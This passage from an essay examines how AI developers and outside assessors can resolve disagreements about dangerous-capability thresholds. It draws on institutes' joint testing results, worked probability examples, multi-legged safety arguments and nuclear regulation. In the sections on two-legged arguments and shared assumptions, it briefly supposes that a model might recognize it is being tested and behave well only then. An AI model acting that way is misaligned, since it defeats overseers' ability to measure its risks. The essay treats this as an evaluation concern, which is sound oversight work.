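| Standard of proof | Both see a 10% chance of danger, but only one calls that "not crossed" | Ask each side for a probability, and for the probability at which it would say "crossed" |
| Chance variation | Each side made only a few attempts | Make many more attempts without changing anything else |
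| Bias on either side | The developer wants to release the model, or the assessor wants to keep its access | Add a third assessor who has seen neither conclusion |

These tests work best if the two sides change one thing at a time. If they switch to the same version of the model but keep their own prompts, and the gap closes, the difference in versions was the cause. If they also change the prompts, they won't know which change closed the gap.

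Suppose the two sides disagree about whether a model can replace a junior researcher. They could restate that threshold as a specific event and each estimate its probability. The event might be that, by the end of June, the company gives the model a week-long project meant for a new hire, and a panel of senior researchers accepts the result without knowing who did the work. If both sides say 20%, they agree about the model and were arguing about what "replace" means. If one says 5% and the other 60%, they disagree about the model, and the result in June will show whose estimate was closer.

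Chance is most likely to make the two checks disagree when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose that a model crosses a threshold if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts, and that its true success rate is 60%. Two equally competent teams that make ten attempts each will reach opposite verdicts about 28% of the time. With 100 attempts each, this falls to about 3%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who replicate a developer's tests often concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a threshold. That is a sensible use of their time, but they should expect more disagreements on these results than on others.

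Bias is the hardest explanation to test. A developer has a commercial reason to judge its model safe enough, and an outside assessor may depend on the developer's goodwill or on donors who worry about AI. A third assessor helps only if it doesn't share these pressures, and one like that is hard to find in such a small field.

### What the AI institutes found when they tested together

Government AI institutes from several countries have run the same tests to see whether they get the same results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) lists three joint exercises that their international network has published and reports finding no later ones.

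In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's scores on a set of school math problems initially differed by more than 5 percentage points across the institutes. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same examples.

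The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on how much the model could write. After these corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The scores don't matter much, because the institutes knew the test was probably too easy. But if 90% had been a threshold, Singapore's first score would have put the model on the wrong side of it because of a software problem.

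On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. This time the gap came from prompting rather than a bug. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts, while the others gave only basic instructions. Neither approach is wrong in itself, so the institutes looked at the range of results across approaches. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the most relevant, since an attacker would also try to improve the prompts.

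In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which tested models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025)). In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the network tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of this exercise. For the hacking tests, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Changing the prompts or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. That result was probably specific to those two models, because AISI has since found that raising such limits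 does change agents' measured ability.

The exception was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It affected one of the two models, but the report contradicts itself about which. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose, and its average score on one set of tasks fell by about 39%. In the list of key findings, Model F got worse and Model E was "largely unaffected". UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary for a wider audience, repeats the version in the key findings. Somebody probably swapped the labels. A careful reader can find this mistake without running either model, although confirming which version is right might take a rerun.

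Faults in the tests also affected the results. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The tasks were still solvable, but a team that fixed these problems would probably have got higher scores from the same models.

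Chance played a large part too. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 of 79 easier tasks, and Model F did so in 45. Two teams that made one attempt at each task could easily have disagreed about what either model could do. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

In the other half of the exercise, the institutes tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about whether an agent had behaved safely in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages the judges were more lenient. Singapore AISI's follow-up, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, notes that automated and human evaluations may differ because of "differing opinions on a task and its context". Two sides can therefore disagree about the same behavior because they apply the safety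 criteria differently.

These exercises tested methods with definite scores. Experts making a tacit judgment would have the same problems and would then have to agree on what the scores meant. Three cooperative institutes needed weeks of meetings to agree on school math, so a developer and an assessor should expect to need longer.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer says its model hasn't crossed a threshold, but there is a 10% chance that it has. Out of 1,000 such judgments, 100 would be wrong and 900 would be right.

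Suppose also that auditors find the developer's reasoning faulty in 60% of the crossed cases and 40% of the uncrossed ones. The 40% figure is high because people often argue badly for true conclusions. Outside testers say "crossed" in 70% of the crossed cases and 10% of the uncrossed ones. All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Result | Crossed cases | Uncrossed cases | Chance that the model has crossed |
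|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors fault the reasoning | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 900 × 0.4 = 360 | 60 ÷ 420 = 14% |
| Testers say "crossed" | 100 × 0.7 = 70 | 900 × 0.1 = 90 | 70 ÷ 160 = 44% |
| Testers say "not crossed" | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 900 × 0.9 = 810 | 30 ÷ 840 = 3.6% |
| Developer passes both checks, errors independent | 100 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 | 900 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 486 | 12 ÷ 498 = 2.4% |
| Developer passes both checks, errors overlap fully | 30 | 540 | 30 ÷ 570 = 5.3% |

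A failed audit raises the chance that a case is crossed only from 10% to 14%, because faulty reasoning is 1.5 times as common in crossed cases as in uncrossed ones. A verdict of "crossed" from the testers is much stronger evidence, since it is seven times as common in crossed cases. Even then, the developer is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Crossed cases are so rare that the testers' 90 false alarms outnumber their 70 correct warnings.

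If the errors are independent and the testers contradict the developer, the chance that the model has crossed still depends on the audit's result. It is 34% if the reasoning was sound (28 of 82 cases) and 54% if it was faulty (42 of 78).

The last two rows of the table differ because two checks can fail on the same models. If their errors overlap fully, the auditors also pass all 30 crossed cases that the testers miss. The testers' 90 false alarms are all among the 360 uncrossed cases that the auditors also fault, so 540 uncrossed cases pass both checks. The chance that a model that passes both has crossed is then more than twice as high as with independent errors.

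It is also higher than the 3.6% after the hands-on test alone, so passing the audit as well makes the model look slightly more dangerous. This is because the auditors pass every crossed case that the testers missed, but only two-thirds of the uncrossed cases that the testers cleared. Real checks are unlikely to overlap so completely, but anyone who treats two passes as independent will probably be overconfident.

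### Safety arguments with two legs

Safety engineers have faced the same problem with the software that protects dangerous machinery. They sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, which they call a two-legged argument. They hope that if one line of evidence fails, the other will still support the claim.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a simplified mathematical model of such an argument for the claim that a safety system will fail less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. For the testing leg, engineers run the system many times without a failure. For the verification leg, they prove mathematically that the program matches its specification, the written description of what it should do.

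The tests are only as good as the oracle, which decides whether each response was correct, and the proof is only as good as the specification. Errors in the two are likely to occur together, because engineers who misunderstand what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but smaller than the drop to 1.4% you would get by multiplying the two doubts. The benefit shrinks as doubts about the specification and the oracle become more closely connected.

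Littlewood and Wright also found that a favorable result from a second leg can reduce confidence. In another example, an expert starts 80% confident in the claim. About 10,000 tests without a failure raise that confidence to 99.96%, but adding a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7%.

The drop makes sense because the expert thought the program was probably very reliable but gave it only about a 1% chance of being flawless. A proof that it is flawless is therefore surprising, and a wrong specification could explain it. In the model, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification, so the proof raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

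The researchers call their results largely neutral on whether this would happen with real experts, and some of the numbers behind the example look unrealistic. But the basic idea applies to AI. If assessors expected at least a few lapses and a model behaves perfectly in thousands of tests, they may reasonably wonder whether it recognized that it was being tested.

### How the British nuclear industry does it

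Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires two kinds of assurance for important safety software. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls them production excellence and independent confidence building.

Production excellence requires the company to show that the software was well made, from the original specification to the final tests on site. For independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, how it was made and the supplier's tests. A record audit and a hands-on reassessment would both be part of independent confidence building.

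The guide explains why ONR doesn't rely on testing alone. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands would take about 46,000 tests with no failures. ONR considers this level of reliability the best anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system.

Several of ONR's other rules would suit AI models:

- A stronger leg can reduce what is required of the other, but both have to be sound.
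- The independent team should use different methods from the supplier's wherever that is reasonably practicable.
- The team should normally check the finished product. For an AI model, this would mean the release version, not an early checkpoint.
- If the team finds a significant number of faults, the company can't just correct them. It has to re-examine how it made the software, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks.

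If outsiders contradicted a developer's conclusion about a model, that last rule would require the developer to change the conclusion, find out why its own process had missed the problem, and check whether the same thing had happened with other models.

The comparison is limited because a reactor's safety software does a fixed job that engineers specify, whereas nobody can fully specify what a general-purpose AI model should do. ONR also wants safety software to be as simple as possible, and AI developers can't make their models comparably simple. They would therefore find it much harder to show production excellence, so any judgment of a model's safety would have to rely more on the independent checks.

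### The legs may share assumptions

Critics can object that the two checks are rarely independent. A developer and an outside tester may both assume that the model doesn't recognize when it is being tested, that the best prompts known bring out most of its ability, or that failing a certain task rules out a certain danger. If a shared assumption is wrong, both checks may fail.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much this matters. In their example, each leg would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that they are false. One leg alone then justifies 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The value of adding another leg depends on how likely it is that both sets of assumptions are false together:

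| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81%, no better than one leg |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

They also doubt that assumptions are ever fully independent. If engineers discover they were wrong about one thing, that suggests they don't understand the system well, so they should become less sure of their other assumptions.

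Bloomfield and Littlewood reply that people may understand the weaknesses of an argument better than those of a complex system, so they may be able to design a second leg that avoids the weaknesses of the first. The drawback is that each leg can then assume less, so it probably needs more evidence.

An AI assessor could do this by listing the assumptions in the developer's argument and choosing a test that doesn't depend on them. If the developer relied on simulated tasks, the assessor could study real use. If it relied on the model's reasoning traces, the assessor could use tools that examine the model's internal states. This reply seems right, but it conflicts with blinding, because assessors have to read at least part of the developer's argument to know which assumptions to avoid. One person could read the argument and choose the tests, and people who haven't read it could run them.

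Agreement between a developer and an assessor means much less if both used the same tasks, model version and software, as it did for the psychiatrists who diagnosed patients from the same recording.

### Who should act on an unresolved disagreement?

Sometimes the two sides exchange transcripts, rerun the tests and still disagree. Somebody then has to decide whether the developer can release the model or keep using it.

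The developer usually makes that decision now. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, says that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes but don't replace them. The developer knows its model best and has to carry out whatever it decides. But it also profits from releasing the model, and it would be deciding whether its own experts had made a mistake.

A better default would be for the developer to apply the stronger safeguards until the disagreement is resolved. In the worked example, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 44% once the testers say it has. Stronger safeguards are then worthwhile if wrongly leaving them out would do more than about 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly applying them (90 ÷ 70). After two independent passes, the chance is 2.4%, and leaving them out would have to do about 40 times as much harm (486 ÷ 12).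 For catastrophic risks, the harm may easily exceed even that ratio.

Developers could reasonably object that this gives one assessor too much power. In the example, testers wrongly contradict the developer in 90 of the 1,000 cases, and each mistake could delay a useful product. Developers might respond by choosing lenient assessors. A deadline would limit the damage. For example, the developer could apply the safeguards for 60 days while a third assessor, whom neither side had chosen, examined the disputed point.

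Within the company, people who didn't make the original judgment, such as the board, should make the decision. ONR follows a similar principle for the most important systems and requires people independent of the checkers to show that the checks were adequate. It also makes the company that runs the system responsible for restoring confidence in it, so the independent team doesn't have to prove that the system is dangerous.

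Nuclear companies also answer to a regulator that can judge whether they have done enough. The EU's AI Office could fill that role for AI developers, since it has the power to evaluate a model itself. In the United States, a developer that ignored a dissenting assessor might face informal government pressure, but no published rule would require it to respond. An assessor such as METR can disagree publicly but can't stop a release.

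### Should the disagreement be published?

The main argument for publishing disagreements is that the public has little other protection when nobody can force a developer to act. Customers, legislators and other developers can respond to a disagreement only if they know about it. Publication also builds a record of who was right. If assessors publish only when they agree with developers, readers will think developers' judgments are more reliable than they are.

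The arguments against publishing are also serious. An assessor that describes how it brought out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse the model. The evidence may include trade secrets, and a developer that expects public criticism may stop giving assessors access. Early disagreements can be false alarms. If Singapore's institute had published its first math score, readers would have seen a large disagreement caused by software settings rather than by the model.

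Most of these problems concern when to publish and how much detail to give. An assessor could give the two sides a fixed period to look for errors, then publish both original conclusions along with any changes and the reasons for them. METR did something close to this in its sabotage review of Opus 4.6 by publishing its reviews of both versions of Anthropic's report. It also promised a further review if changes in Anthropic's public version materially affected METR's opinions.

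If the details are too dangerous to publish, the assessor can withhold the prompts and transcripts but still name the disputed threshold and give each side's probability. Readers couldn't check the evidence, but they would know that two groups of experts had seen it and disagreed.

The two sides should settle these terms before testing starts. Singapore AISI reports that after their pilot, the AI institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. A developer has less reason to resist publication while it still expects the assessor to agree with it. An assessor that has promised to publish whatever the result also can't quietly drop an awkward one.
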